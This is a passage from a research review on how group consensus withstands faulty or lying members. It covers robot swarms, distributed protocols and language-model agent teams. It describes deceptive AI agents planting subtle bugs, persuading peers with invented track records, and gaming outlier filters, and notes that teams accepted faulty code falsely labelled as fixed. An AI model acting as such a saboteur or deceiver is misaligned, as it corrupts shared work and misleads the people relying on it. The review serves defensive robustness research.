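*Cross-inhibition leads to group consensus despite the presence of strongly opinionated minorities* (Reina, Zakir and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment that did include zealots. It used 100 Kilobots and two equally good options, with the zealots divided evenly between the options. With 20 zealots, the robots using direct-switch failed to agree within an hour, while those using cross-inhibition reached agreement quickly and kept it. Even four zealots kept a direct-switch swarm undecided for most of the hour. With 30 zealots,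 a cross-inhibition swarm often formed a large majority but changed sides more than once. These reversals happened below the theoretical limit of 40%, as expected in a small group, where chance can upset a majority that is stable in the equations.

### How disturbance can remove the wrong outcome

Moderate disturbance sometimes made cross-inhibition more accurate. Random messages can push a group out of a bad decision, and Zakir and colleagues found that disturbance can also make the bad decision itself unstable.

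Every majority loses supporters to disturbance and has to replace them by recruiting undecided members. B's supporters send fewer messages than A's because B is worse, so they replace their losses more slowly. As a disturbance split evenly between the options increases, B's majority therefore becomes unsustainable first. In the equations, this happens at about $\eta=0.26$ with the qualities of the running case. At that level, A still holds about 79% of the members, and the group reaches that majority from any starting point. Accuracy is highest around this level because further disturbance only erodes the majority for A.

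In AlphaGalileo's *Bee-inspired algorithm helps robot swarms reach consensus*, Reina concludes that "robust collective systems need not always eliminate every source of noise". This depends on which option the noise favours. If all of it favours A, B's majority vanishes at just under $\eta=0.1$. If all of it favours B, A's majority, the correct outcome, vanishes at 0.149. Designers who add noise to improve accuracy can keep it balanced, but an attacker has every reason to skew it.

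### The same rule as an agreement protocol

Setting $q_a=q_b=1$ and $\eta=0$ in the cross-inhibition equations leaves $da/dt=a(u-b)$ and $db/dt=b(u-a)$. These equations describe the average behaviour of a computer science protocol for networks of very simple devices. *A Simple Population Protocol for Fast Robust Approximate Majority*, by Angluin, Aspnes and Eisenstat, presents the protocol as a fast way for the devices to determine which of two values is more common among them.

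Each member is in one of three states: x, y or blank. At each step, two randomly chosen members interact, one as speaker and one as listener. The speaker keeps its state. A blank listener adopts the speaker's value, a listener with the opposite value becomes blank, and any other listener stays the same. The protocol is cross-inhibition without option quality, since a member's value doesn't affect how often it speaks.

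Angluin and colleagues proved that a group of $n$ members very probably reaches consensus within order $n\log n$ meetings, even when it starts evenly divided. The constant in their proof is 6,769, which they call a gross overestimate. In their simulations, an evenly divided group needed about $3n\log n$ meetings, or about 1,400 for a hundred members.

The initial majority wins with high probability only if its lead is large enough. Angluin and colleagues required a lead that grows faster than $\sqrt n\log n$. *Approximate Majority With Catalytic Inputs* (2020) reports a later analysis that lowered this to order $\sqrt{n\log n}$, and *DejaVu* (2026) gives the same order as the minimum the rule needs. Chance alone can move the lead by about $\sqrt{n\log n}$ over $n\log n$ random meetings, so a smaller lead may disappear before the group converges.

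Similar reasoning explains how many Byzantine members the protocol tolerates. $z$ Byzantine members speak in about $z\log n$ of the $n\log n$ meetings, and each time they can shift the lead by at most one. When $z$ is much smaller than $\sqrt n$, their combined effect is smaller than the lead the theorem requires, so the majority still wins. A Byzantine member may pretend to be in any state and base its choice on the state of the whole group and on whom it is talking to, but it cannot choose whom it meets or how often.

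Even a few Byzantine members can keep pulling honest ones away from the consensus, so the theorem guarantees only that all but about $\sqrt n$ of the honest members will hold the majority value. They very probably keep it for a time that grows exponentially with $\sqrt n$. In the very long run, the Byzantine members can drive every honest member into the blank state, after which no honest member can recruit another.

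### Order √n against one third of n

The approximate-majority protocol tolerates far fewer liars than the classical theorems allow. In a group of 10,000, its theorem covers only numbers of liars well below $\sqrt n$, which is 100, or 1% of the members, while the classical one-third bound covers 3,333. In a group of 100, $\sqrt n$ is 10, but the theorem gives the limit only up to a constant factor, so it does not show whether ten liars are too many.

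Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance reaches the one-third bound at a cost:

| | Approximate majority | Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Liars tolerated | Fewer than order $\sqrt n$ | Fewer than $n/3$ |
| Identities | None | Every member must recognize every other |
| Memory | One of three states | A record of proposals and of who has accepted them |
| Messages for one decision among 100 members | About 1,400 | About 20,000 |
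| Duration | Very long, but not forever | Permanent |
| Guarantee | Nearly all honest members hold the initial majority value, if its lead was large enough | Honest members never carry out different requests under the same number |

Approximate majority needs no identities because meetings are random, so each liar gets only its fair share of them. If a lying AI agent could send ten times as many messages as the others, it would have the influence of ten liars. A group of agents on an open network would have to prevent that, and the obvious way is to identify the senders, which would reduce the advantage of a rule that needs no identities.

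The difference in the number of messages is not fundamental either. Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance sends more because every member reports to every other, but *Fast Byzantine Agreement* (Braud-Santoni, Guerraoui and Huc) describes a randomized agreement procedure whose communication and time grow only as a power of $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of members.

The guarantees differ most in whether a member knows when the decision is final. In Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance, an agent with 67 matching commit messages knows this and can act on the decision. In approximate majority, members may change their values at any time and generally do not know when the group has converged. This may not matter if the group only needs to keep moving in the same direction, but it matters a great deal if an agent is about to make a payment.

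The three-state protocol tolerates so few liars mainly because it is so simple. *Byzantine-Resilient Population Protocols* (Busch and Kowalski, 2021) presents protocols for anonymous members that tolerate a fixed fraction of liars, $n/c$ for some constant $c$, even if the adversary chooses whom to corrupt while the protocol is running. These protocols take somewhat longer, and each member needs a number of states that grows with $\log n$ instead of three.

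Their protocols alternate between a phase in which opposing values cancel out and a phase in which the surviving values spread to blank members, which roughly doubles the lead. In one version, each honest member can cancel at most once and copy at most once per phase, so a liar cannot cancel the same member's value repeatedly within a phase. The fraction may still be well below one third, since the theorem does not give the size of $c$.

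Busch and Kowalski prove that no protocol can protect a majority whose lead is less than $2f$ from $f$ corrupted members. If these members come from the larger side, they can overturn the majority by acting as if they had always preferred the other option, because no one can distinguish them from members that really did. In a group split 59 to 41, ten such members can make the split look like 49 to 51.

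### Worst-case bounds and simulated tolerance

Two results for much the same rule give different limits because they assume different attacks. Angluin and colleagues proved that the protocol withstands fewer than $\sqrt n$ corrupted members, whatever strategy they use. Reina and colleagues found that a group can withstand 40% of its members being zealots if the zealots never change their opinion and are evenly divided between the options.

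D'Amore and colleagues proved their results only for noise that changes messages evenly in all directions. If the noise changes fewer than one message in three, a large majority forms quickly and lasts for a long time. Above that level, the group soon loses track of the initial majority, even if the group started out unanimous.

Suppose ten corrupted members join ninety honest ones who must choose between two equally good options and start in a deadlock, with a third undecided. If five corrupted members always push A and five always push B, the disturbance is far below the limit of 0.4, and any small lead grows into a majority. But if all ten push whichever option is behind at the moment, the equations show that they can wipe out any lead smaller than about 20 members. Unlike fixed zealots, Byzantine members can do this, because the definition lets them know the state of the whole group.

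This also helps explain the square root. In an evenly divided group, chance creates a lead of about $\sqrt n$. Liars who always help the weaker side can cancel a lead of about twice their number, so far fewer than $\sqrt n$ liars cannot maintain the deadlock. If one option starts with a lead that is a large share of the group, the equations suggest that liars must make up a fixed share of the group to overturn it. The $\sqrt n$ bound may therefore be too pessimistic for groups that start with a clear majority.

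Other simple rules have bounds of the same order. Under the 3-Majority rule, each member adopts the most common opinion among three members picked at random. *3-Majority and 2-Choices with Many Opinions* (2025) cites a proof that, for a fixed number of options, this rule still converges quickly if an adversary rewrites the opinions of up to order $\sqrt n$ members in every round. The paper lists convergence under an adversary as a direction for further research.

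Corrupted members can overturn a majority even if they are only partly stubborn. In *Undecided State Dynamics with Stubborn Agents*, Berenbrink, Biermeier and Hahn (2024) studied the three-state rule when supporters of one option ignore a contradiction with probability $p$. If $x_1$ members support that option and $x_2$ support the more popular one, the stubborn side wins once $p$ is clearly above $1-x_1/x_2$. In a large group split 40% to 60%, the minority therefore wins if its members ignore slightly more than one contradiction in three. An AI agent that is a little too attached to its first answer might do that even if no one has tampered with it.

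One successful attack is enough to prove that a group is unsafe, whereas simulating a single strategy cannot prove it safe from all of them. In the equations for the approximate-majority protocol, fixed zealots for one option eventually convert all the honest members of a large group if the zealots make up more than about 13.4% of it, even if every honest member started with the other option. The three-state rule therefore cannot match the one-third bound. In a group of 10,000, the existing theorem covers well under 100 liars and the attack requires about 1,340, and neither result shows what happens between those numbers.

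## Attacks on robot swarms that use insect rules

A swarm of a hundred robots has to find its options before it can vote on them, and equations for very large groups usually leave out this search. Chance also matters more in a small swarm. Researchers have therefore added corrupted members to simulated and physical swarms and measured how well the swarms still performed.

### Five decision rules against three attackers

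Canciani and colleagues simulated 100 robots that begin with no opinion and do not know how many options there are. A robot must come close to an option to judge it, can remember only one, and tells its neighbours only where that option is. The swarm has two, four or six options. One is the best, and the others are all equally good or worse.

Four of the five decision rules combine two choices. A robot takes either the opinion of one random neighbour or the most common opinion among the messages it has received (majority polling). If that opinion conflicts with its own, it uses either direct-switch or cross-inhibition. Under the fifth rule, 3-unanimity, a robot picks three messages and ignores them unless all three agree. This rule was too strict for the swarm to reach its quorum of 80 robots when there were more options or the options were closer in quality, even without attackers.

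There were three kinds of attacker: contrarians, robots that change their opinion at every step, and a sect of zealots. All of them broadcast at the full rate. In a test with six options, contrarians made swarms less accurate as well as slower. Robots that kept changing their opinion did much more damage when there were more options.

The sect was effective with very few members. One case had four options, and the three inferior ones were worth only 40% as much as the best. Five zealots promoting the same inferior option were enough to make the swarm choose it under most of the rules. Swarms using the two rules with majority polling resisted best.

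This is worse than the large-group equations suggest. For direct-switch with five zealots, the equations predict that about 87 of the 95 honest robots will support the best option in the long run, even if few supported it at first. The difference probably comes from the start of the process. Honest robots need time to find an option, while zealots can promote theirs immediately. If 80 robots support the poor option before many have heard of the best one, the swarm has chosen the poor option, even if the best one would have overtaken it later.

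Majority polling makes such an early takeover harder. If one message in five promotes the worse of two options, a robot that copies a random message picks that option 20% of the time, but a robot that follows the majority of seven messages picks it only about 3% of the time. Once most messages promote the worse option, polling makes robots more likely to pick it. If 60% of messages promote it, a robot that polls seven picks it 71% of the time, compared with 60% for a robot that copies one.

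Cross-inhibition also made swarms more resilient in most tests, although it needs no more information or computation than direct-switch. The team combined cross-inhibition with majority polling only after seeing which components did best, and the combined rule then did best in most cases. Its advantage was clearest against contrarians. The team credits majority polling for the resilience against the sect.

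The researchers also ran 20 preliminary trials with 50 Kilobots and two options. They compared the two cross-inhibition rules, with and without five contrarians, and the results agreed with the simulations. Neither these trials nor the later Kilobot runs by Zakir and colleagues included zealots, so neither tested the most damaging attack.

### Swarms in which only some members poll

Polling many neighbours takes more communication than copying one. In *Collective Robustness of Heterogeneous Decision-Makers Against Stubborn Individuals*, Antonic, Zakir and colleagues (2024) used equations to test whether every member needs to poll many neighbours. Some members copied one neighbour, and the rest followed the majority among eight neighbours. The group started evenly divided between two options and reached a decision when 70% of its honest members supported the same one.

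In the running case, A is worth 1, B is worth 0.8, and the zealots all push B. For direct-switch, the equations give these outcomes:

| Zealots in a group of 100 | Every honest member copies one neighbour | Every honest member polls eight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | A | A |
| 6 to 9 | No decision | A |
| 10 to 12 | No decision | B |
| 13 or more | B | B |

Majority polling removes the deadlock, so the group tolerates nine zealots instead of five. But with ten, it chooses B, whereas without majority polling it would have made no decision.

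Whether that counts as an improvement depends on how harmful a deadlock is. Antonic and colleagues score a correct choice as a loss of 0, a wrong choice as the difference in quality between the options, and a deadlock as a loss of 1. With ten zealots, majority polling therefore reduces the loss from 1 to 0.2. This scoring suits a swarm that needs a new home, but not agents voting on a large payment.

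Averaged over many levels of difficulty and numbers of zealots, swarms did as well when 80% to 85% of members polled eight neighbours and the rest copied a single one as when everyone polled eight. This held only for direct-switch. While the members who polled were a minority, each extra unit of polling effort reduced the average loss more than three times as much as it did once they were the majority.

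With majority polling, direct-switch also did better than cross-inhibition, which is hard to reconcile with the combined rule's success in the earlier simulations. Differences between the two studies could explain this. Canciani and colleagues simulated individual robots that had to discover up to six options, and the combined rule had its clearest advantage against contrarians. Antonic and colleagues considered two known options in a very large group, with zealots as the only attackers. Neither study establishes one best rule for all attacks.

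### Robots that gather where others are waiting

Robots can also influence one another without sending opinions. BEECLUST is a rule modelled on young honeybees, which gather in the warmest part of the hive although most cannot find it alone. A robot wanders until it bumps into something. It turns away from walls, but when it meets another robot, it measures the temperature and waits there, longer if the spot is warm. Other robots can easily bump into the waiting ones, so a cluster grows.

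In *Collective Decision Making in a Swarm of Robots* (2015), Kengyel, Zahadat and colleagues ran ten robots in an arena with one spot heated to 36°C and another to 32°C. The robots spent 67% of their time at the warmer spot and less than 5% at the cooler one. The researchers then fixed an eleventh robot in place at the cooler spot as a "social seed". Time at the warmer spot fell to 26%, and time at the cooler spot rose to 46%. In an earlier simulation, the swarm had needed three such seeds to prefer the cooler spot.

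The effect was weaker when the robots looked for light instead of heat. In *Robotic oligarchy*, Stefanec, Szopek and colleagues (2017) placed up to two seeds at the dimmer of two bright spots. The median share of robots at the dimmer spot at the end of a run was 15% without seeds, 20% with one and 35% with two. The brighter spot was two and a half times as bright, so perhaps the robots could detect the difference more easily.

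A social seed works like the robots that drew cockroaches to a lighter shelter, since it attracts others by staying in place. BEECLUST normally corrects mistakes because each robot eventually stops waiting and moves on. When Kengyel and colleagues switched off the lamp at the warmer spot, the cluster there broke up and most of the robots later gathered at the other spot. A seed never leaves, so the cluster keeps re-forming around it.

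Broken sensors did much less harm. The team added seven robots whose sensors always read 0°C to a swarm of three working ones. The broken robots never waited, but they still bumped into the others and prompted them to measure. The working robots gathered no less successfully than before. This is weak evidence of robustness because the three working robots showed no significant preference for the warmer spot even without the broken ones.

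The effect of a faulty sensor probably also depends on whether it reads too high or too low. A sensor stuck at 36°C would make a robot wait a long time wherever it met another, so the robot would act more like a social seed. A test with sensors stuck at 0°C covers only the harmless kind of fault.

### False trails

An ant's scent trail is a message that remains after the ant has moved on. In *Hacking the Colony*, Aswale, López and colleagues (2022) simulated 1,024 ants that use such trails to find food, and replaced some of them with "detractors". Detractors lay the same food scent as honest ants, but around the nest, where it doesn't lead to food. Honest ants follow it in circles. Whenever a detractor passes through the nest, its scent returns to full strength.

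With 32 detractors, about 3% of the colony, the average honest ant collected 0.14 pieces of food instead of 21.74. Only 13% of the honest ants brought back any food. If the false scent never evaporated, just four detractors cut the harvest to 5% of normal.

The rule for combining scents helps explain why an attack can succeed with so few detractors. When two ants mark the same place, the simulation keeps the stronger mark instead of adding them. A hundred honest ants on a good trail therefore can't make it stronger than one detractor's fresh trail, although they would easily win a vote against that detractor.

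The defence adds a warning scent. An ant that follows a food trail without finding food gradually loses patience and leaves a stronger and stronger warning. Other ants ignore any place where the warning is stronger than the food scent. At the best settings, over 96% of honest ants found food, and the harvest rose from 0.14 to more than 8 pieces per ant, still less than half the normal harvest. The defence failed when half the colony consisted of detractors whose scent never faded, because their false trails outlasted the warnings.

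The simulated detractors laid only food scent. A smarter attacker could also lay warning scent on good trails, which would make honest ants avoid the food.

Luna and Lu (2025), in *Robust Mitigation Strategy for Misleading Pheromone Trails in Foraging Robot Swarms*, tried to identify the robots responsible. In their simulations, 24 foragers share digital waypoints, and detractors send them to sites where they are trapped. The defence works as follows:

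1. It groups waypoints that lie close together, then links groups that have an author in common.
2. It estimates how long a trip to each waypoint should take.
3. If a forager does not return in time, every author linked to that waypoint gets a strike.
4. A robot with five strikes can no longer take part. If the missing forager turns up later, the linked authors lose a strike or return to the swarm.

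Without detractors, the swarm collected about 85% of the available resources. This fell to 58% with one detractor for every ten foragers, and to 44% with one for every two. The defence improved foraging by about 16% at the lower ratio and 12% at the higher one, and it greatly reduced the number of trapped robots. Most of the damage came early. With the most detractors, captures peaked in the fourth minute and had almost stopped by the sixteenth.

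Because a strike applies to a whole linked group, the swarm can isolate several detractors at once, but it can also isolate an honest robot that marked a place near a false waypoint. The method also requires every waypoint to carry its author's identity, whereas an ant's scent trail doesn't identify the ant that left it.

### Making false reports expensive

If members have identities, a swarm can also penalize them for bad information. It can do this with a blockchain, a shared record that each member stores and that no single member can secretly change. A blockchain can contain a program, called a smart contract, that every member runs with the same result, so the contract can act as a referee without any one robot being in charge. Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo (2018) showed in *Managing Byzantine Robots via Blockchain Technology in a Swarm Robotics Collective Decision* that this approach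 can help a swarm identify and exclude Byzantine robots.

Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, tested the idea with up to 24 physical robots. The robots drove over a floor of black and white tiles to estimate the share of white ones, which was 25%. Each robot could talk only to others within ten centimetres. The contract worked as follows:

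1. A robot pays a stake of 40 tokens to submit its estimate.
2. When the contract has received as many estimates as there are robots, it discards those more than 20 percentage points from the swarm's current estimate. The remaining ones form the new estimate. (In the first round, there is nothing to compare with, so it averages everything.)
3. Robots whose estimates it accepted get their stakes back, plus an equal share of the stakes that the others lost.
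4. The swarm has finished when the estimate changes by less than 0.2 points from one round to the next, after at least three rounds.

For example, if the contract rejects three of 16 estimates, the other 13 robots each get their 40 tokens back and about nine more.

Every robot also receives a basic income, since otherwise none could submit a first estimate. Each robot gets 20 tokens at blocks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on of the record, so the payments become less frequent over time. Blocks are at least 15 seconds apart, so ten hours of basic income pays for at most six estimates. A robot that keeps losing its stake can therefore soon submit almost no estimates.

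The median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points even when nine of the 24 robots always reported 0% white tiles. A plain average would have been off by about nine percentage points. In simulation, liars that sent random values did no more damage than those that always reported 0%. In simulations with 120 robots, a quarter of them liars, the median error stayed below 3 points, and the swarm took less than twice as long to finish as a swarm of eight.

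Nine of 24 robots is 37.5%, above the one-third bound for Byzantine agreement. The result is consistent with the theorem because the robots sign their messages, and with signatures a vote needs only an honest majority. Strobel and colleagues give the same limit of one half for their system. The lying robots sent false tile counts but did not attack the shared record, which a true Byzantine member might do. If the swarm broke into separate clusters, an attacker might need to control only a majority of one cluster.

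The outlier rule has a weakness at the start. If nine liars report 0% and fifteen honest robots report 25%, the first average is about 16%. The false reports are within 20 points of that average, so the contract accepts them until the estimate rises above 20%. The first round can include this many liars by chance, because each round contains whichever 24 estimates arrive first. This weakness may be one reason why swarms with more liars took longer to finish. Strobel and colleagues give another reason, that rejected reports leave fewer valid ones to work with.

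Smarter liars could stay within the accepted range indefinitely. Suppose the nine liars always report 20 points more than the current estimate, the honest robots report 25%, and all the robots report equally often. The estimate then settles at 37%, and the liars get their stakes back every time. Strobel and colleagues expect this kind of attack to do limited damage while honest robots are in the majority. They suggest that robots could first submit an encrypted commitment to their estimates and reveal them later, so that liars could not base their reports on the others'. But the liars would still know the swarm's estimate from the previous round, which is enough for this attack.

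The economy can also penalize honest robots. In one long run, two honest robots sent inaccurate estimates before they had seen much of the floor. They lost their stakes and earned far fewer tokens than other honest robots for the rest of the run.

These robots, which each carry a small Linux computer, could handle the extra load. In ten-hour simulations with 120 robots, each robot sent about 72 megabytes and stored about the same amount. The blockchain software raised average processor use from 5% to 31%. Strobel and colleagues warn that delays could be a problem in tasks where robots rely on the contract to determine their next action. A more basic robot, such as a Kilobot, would need much simpler rules.

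The swarm's membership was fixed, so no robot could vote under several names. For open swarms, Strobel and colleagues propose that existing members lend tokens to newcomers and share their rewards, which would make it costly to vouch for a liar. In *A blockchain-based information market to incentivise cooperation in swarms of self-interested robots*, Van Calck, Pacheco and colleagues (2023) consider robots whose owners have competing interests. The robots buy and sell information, so that cooperation can be profitable even for a selfish robot.

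### From robots to agents that argue

Each robot in these experiments communicates just a location, a number or its presence, so an attacker can gain influence only by sending more messages, sending them earlier or making them last longer. A corrupted language-model agent can do all three, so this part of the evidence probably applies to such agents too. For example, a shared notes file is much like a scent trail if entries are anonymous and nobody deletes old ones.

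Language-model agents can also persuade one another. The robots give every message the same weight, but a language-model agent may give a well-argued lie more weight than a plain statement. In the running case with majority polling, ten zealots are enough to make the group choose B. If each of their messages counted twice, five would be enough. Robot experiments cannot be used to estimate how much extra weight a persuasive agent's messages would have.

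Argument can also help honest members. An AI agent that prefers patch A can send the others a test that patch B fails, and they can run it themselves, whereas a Kilobot can only repeat the location of its preferred option.

The token economy would be harder to transfer to agents that give written answers. It works because the floor has one true share of white tiles, every robot can measure it, and honest measurements cluster around it. Written answers have no obvious equivalent of a difference of 20 percentage points. If sixty agents in a hundred share the same false belief, the forty who are right could count as outliers under a similar rule and lose their stakes.

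Most of the attackers in these experiments also followed fixed scripts. The robots that reported 0% kept doing so even as they ran out of tokens, whereas a language-model agent might respond to the rejections by changing its reports.

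## Experiments on language-model groups with faulty or deceptive members

Researchers have tested how language-model agents respond to false messages by giving groups of them tasks, having some members lie or make mistakes, and recording what the others did.

### Groups asked only to agree

Berdoz and colleagues ran their number game, in which agents only have to agree on a whole number, with groups of 4, 8 or 16. The agents used the 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the Qwen3 language model. A game succeeded if, within 50 rounds, all the honest agents settled on a number that one of them had held at the start.

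Groups without any liars succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 games (67.4% with the larger model and 15.8% with the smaller one). When the instructions mentioned that liars might be present, the larger model's success rate was 59.1% rather than 75.4%, and games took about twice as long.

Groups of 4 also succeeded more often than groups of 16 (46.6% against 33.3%). Part of this difference may arise simply because more agents have to agree in a larger group. If each agent independently has a 95% chance of settling on the common number, all 4 do so 81% of the time, but all 16 only 44% of the time.

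The researchers then combined eight honest agents, all running the larger model, with one to four liars. Even one liar made success much rarer. Most failed games ran out of time, and few ended in agreement on an invalid number.

The rule that two-thirds of all agents must vote to stop helps explain why. With one liar among nine agents, six votes end the game, so it can end even if two of the eight honest agents hold out. With three liars among eleven agents, or four among twelve, ending the game takes eight votes, so a single honest hold-out can block it if the liars vote to continue. The liars had instructions that voting to continue was usually best, and they won if time ran out. They had no reason to steer the group towards a particular number.

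*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* describes a similar game without a vote. It ran for a fixed number of rounds, and the group succeeded if all the honest agents held the same number at the end. Fifteen honest agents ran on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, and saw only the proposals from the previous round. Some liars pushed high numbers and others low ones, to keep the honest agents apart. The table gives the number of games, out of ten, in which the honest agents agreed:

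| Liars | Games of 10 rounds | Games of 20 rounds | Games of 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Two | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Six | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With fifteen honest members, the one-third bound allows up to seven liars, yet six prevented agreement in all 30 games. Extra rounds did not help. The irregular results for two liars are probably noise, since four successes in ten games are compatible with a true success rate from about 17% to 69%.

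These failures are consistent with the theorem, which establishes only that a suitable procedure exists; agents may still fail to find it. The agents were told to move towards the bulk of the proposals, but each had to work out what that meant. When software removed the extreme proposals before the agents saw them, nearly every game succeeded, so the weakness was in how the agents combined the proposals.

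### One faulty member in a working team

Teams with a real task can fail by producing bad work as well as by not agreeing. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one member faulty in each of six existing team designs. The teams ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o and worked on programming, arithmetic puzzles, translation and text grading.

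The researchers introduced errors in two ways. They either rewrote an agent's instructions so that it kept doing its job but added mistakes the other agents were unlikely to detect, or intercepted an honest agent's messages and corrupted a fixed share of the lines, usually 20%. The other agents were not told that anything was wrong.

A faulty agent reduced performance by 23.7% in teams that pass work along a chain, by 10.5% in flat teams whose members all talk to one another, and by 5.5% in teams with a judge or other senior agent. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend hierarchical teams. However, they tested only two designs of each kind, and one of the flat teams had just two members, so the faulty agent was half the group. The senior agents also saw several versions of the same answer, so the advantage may come from comparing answers, which a group without a leader can also do.

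Performance fell most in programming, by 22.6%, compared with 4.7% in translation. A single wrong line can break a program, whereas a translation can still be usable with a poor phrase in it. Syntax errors did less harm than errors of meaning, such as a loop that starts at 1 instead of 0, because the agents spotted syntax errors more easily.

Sometimes an injected error even improved the result. In one case, an agent noticed the planted mistake and asked for a correction, and the revised code also fixed an older, unnoticed mistake. But all six teams accepted faulty code with a comment beside it saying that the bug had been corrected.

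More capable models can do more damage as saboteurs. Rewriting an agent's instructions to make it a saboteur lowered performance by 11.4% with GPT-3.5 and by 18.2% with GPT-4o. The GPT-3.5 saboteurs sometimes stopped following their instructions and corrected their errors when other agents asked them to.

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies. They told every member that it could challenge the others' work, and they added an inspector that read and corrected every message. The table gives the percentage of programming problems that a three-agent chain solved:

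| | No faulty agent | Rewritten instructions | Corrupted messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original team | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Members may challenge | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Added inspector | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

With both the permission to challenge and an inspector, the team recovered 96.4% of the performance it had lost to the saboteur with rewritten instructions. The permission to challenge produced most of this recovery on its own, and it suits a decentralized group because it needs no special member. An inspector handles every message, so a corrupted inspector could do great damage.

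The best layout may also depend on what each agent reads. Dao's (2025) Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis, *Designing Generative Multi-Agent Systems for Collective Intelligence and Resilience*, tested groups that included malicious agents. A group chat was highly vulnerable, while several other layouts, including a "blackboard" or shared workspace, offered some protection. Larger groups were more accurate and more resilient, but they cost more to run. Having agents consider the general principle behind a question before answering it also helped.

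### Honest agents that talk one another out of the right answer

Language-model agents often work together by debating. Each answers a question, reads the others' answers and arguments, and then answers again. A deceptive agent can exploit this process only if the others defer to their peers, and experiments with honest agents show how often they do.

Counting changed answers overstates peer influence, because models also change their answers without it. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), five GPT-4o agents reconsidered questions on which they had disagreed. Agents changed their answers in 37% of cases without seeing anything from their peers. Of the agents that had kept their answers, 29.3% adopted a peer's answer once shown their peers' positions, which amounts to about 18% of all cases. These changes corrected more errors than they introduced when at least one peer had the right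 answer.

*SLMJury* (2026) reports that when three small models debated how to grade an answer and initially disagreed, the correct one gave way to mistaken peers in 35% to 40% of cases. Debate lowered the accuracy of the best small model from 87.8% to 87.0%. When that model debated with two weaker ones, the group's accuracy was 84.5%.

*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that, in some conditions, agents with wrong answers were more likely to correct them after a debate than agents with right answers were to abandon them. Yet the groups' majority votes were less accurate than when each agent reviewed its own work alone.

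This can happen because corrections don't always change the vote. Suppose three of five agents are right on each of two questions. After debate, all five are right on one question, but only two are right on the other. Two agents have corrected themselves and one has gone wrong, yet the group now gets one question right instead of two.

Debate also makes mistakes harder to notice. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra (2026) tested three open models on 2,400 questions. On questions with reference answers, debate was slightly more accurate than a majority vote on the agents' first answers. But compared with agents that reflected alone, it raised the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. A user who treats unanimity as a sign of reliability would therefore be misled more often.

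A deceptive agent's influence may depend on how it presents itself. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* reports that agents defer to authority. In Batra's tests, however, a stated track record swayed agents more than professional status did. An agent can easily invent a track record if nobody keeps a reliable record. Huang and colleagues cite a finding by Amayuelas and colleagues (2024) that an adversary's persuasiveness was crucial to its success in debates.

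### Committed minorities

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, measured how many zealots it takes to overturn a group's settled choice. Agents met in random pairs, and each picked one of two letters, Q or M. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. They remembered only their last few meetings and did not know they belonged to a larger group.

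Groups that started without any history settled on a shared letter, and groups of most models favoured M. Individual agents' initial preferences did not cause this. Llama-3.1-70B agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first meeting, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. By the third meeting, their responses to mixed histories had made them lean towards M, and all 40 test groups ended up using it.

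The researchers then started groups in full agreement on one letter and added agents committed to the other. The smallest number that converted the whole group varied enormously:

| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama-2-70B | 24 | 16 | 11 |

The share needed therefore ranged from 2% to 67%, apart from the Llama-3.1 groups that abandoned Q without any pressure. No single threshold applies to language-model agents in general. The result is also weak evidence about resistance to false claims, because neither letter is better and copying a partner is a sensible way to play.

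Group size can also matter. *Group Size Effects and Collective Misalignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that interaction can amplify, create or reverse a bias, and that the effect does not change steadily as the group grows. Results from tests with ten agents may therefore not hold for a hundred.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, fitted an equation to this kind of conformity. They showed an agent how many others supported each of two opinions and asked which it supported, for nine models and a hundred pairs of opinions. If $m$ is the lead of the first opinion as a share of the group, the probability that the agent supports it is

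$$P(m)=\frac{1}{2}\left\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)]+1\right\}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and $h$ measures its own preference for the first opinion. With $\beta=2$ and $h=0.2$, an agent in an evenly split group picks the first opinion 69% of the time. If 94% of the group supports the other opinion, the agent picks the first only about 6% of the time. The majority therefore persists, even though every agent would favor the first opinion if the group were evenly split.

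A group of language-model agents can stay in the wrong state after the agents that pushed it there have left. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to 50 ordinary ones running Gemma 3 27B, then removed them. On a question about gender and biological sex, the ordinary agents switched sides and stayed there after the removal. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

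The paper refers to "small numbers" of adversaries, but 35 in 85 is 41% of the group. Fewer would be enough in other cases. In the example with $\beta=2$ and $h=0.2$, about 20 stubborn agents would tip a group of 50 if the others counted them as ordinary members.

The equation also applies to the running case, in which ten members always push option B and the other ninety start evenly divided. The group appears to be split 45 to 55, so $m=-0.1$. Whether the ten zealots win depends on how clearly the honest agents can see that A is better. With $\beta=2$, the honest agents move to A if their preference $h$ for it is above 0.1, and to B if it is below. At $h=0.1$, an agent facing an even split picks A 60% of the time.

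### False beliefs without a liar

*Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) presents a task in which every member is honest but some have misleading evidence. The group must identify a country's flag, and each agent sees only a small piece of it. A red and white piece might come from Austria's flag or Yemen's. Agents meet in pairs, and one tells the other its guess and a reason. Part of the motivation was a July 2026 incident in which a false belief spread among AI agents through a message board.

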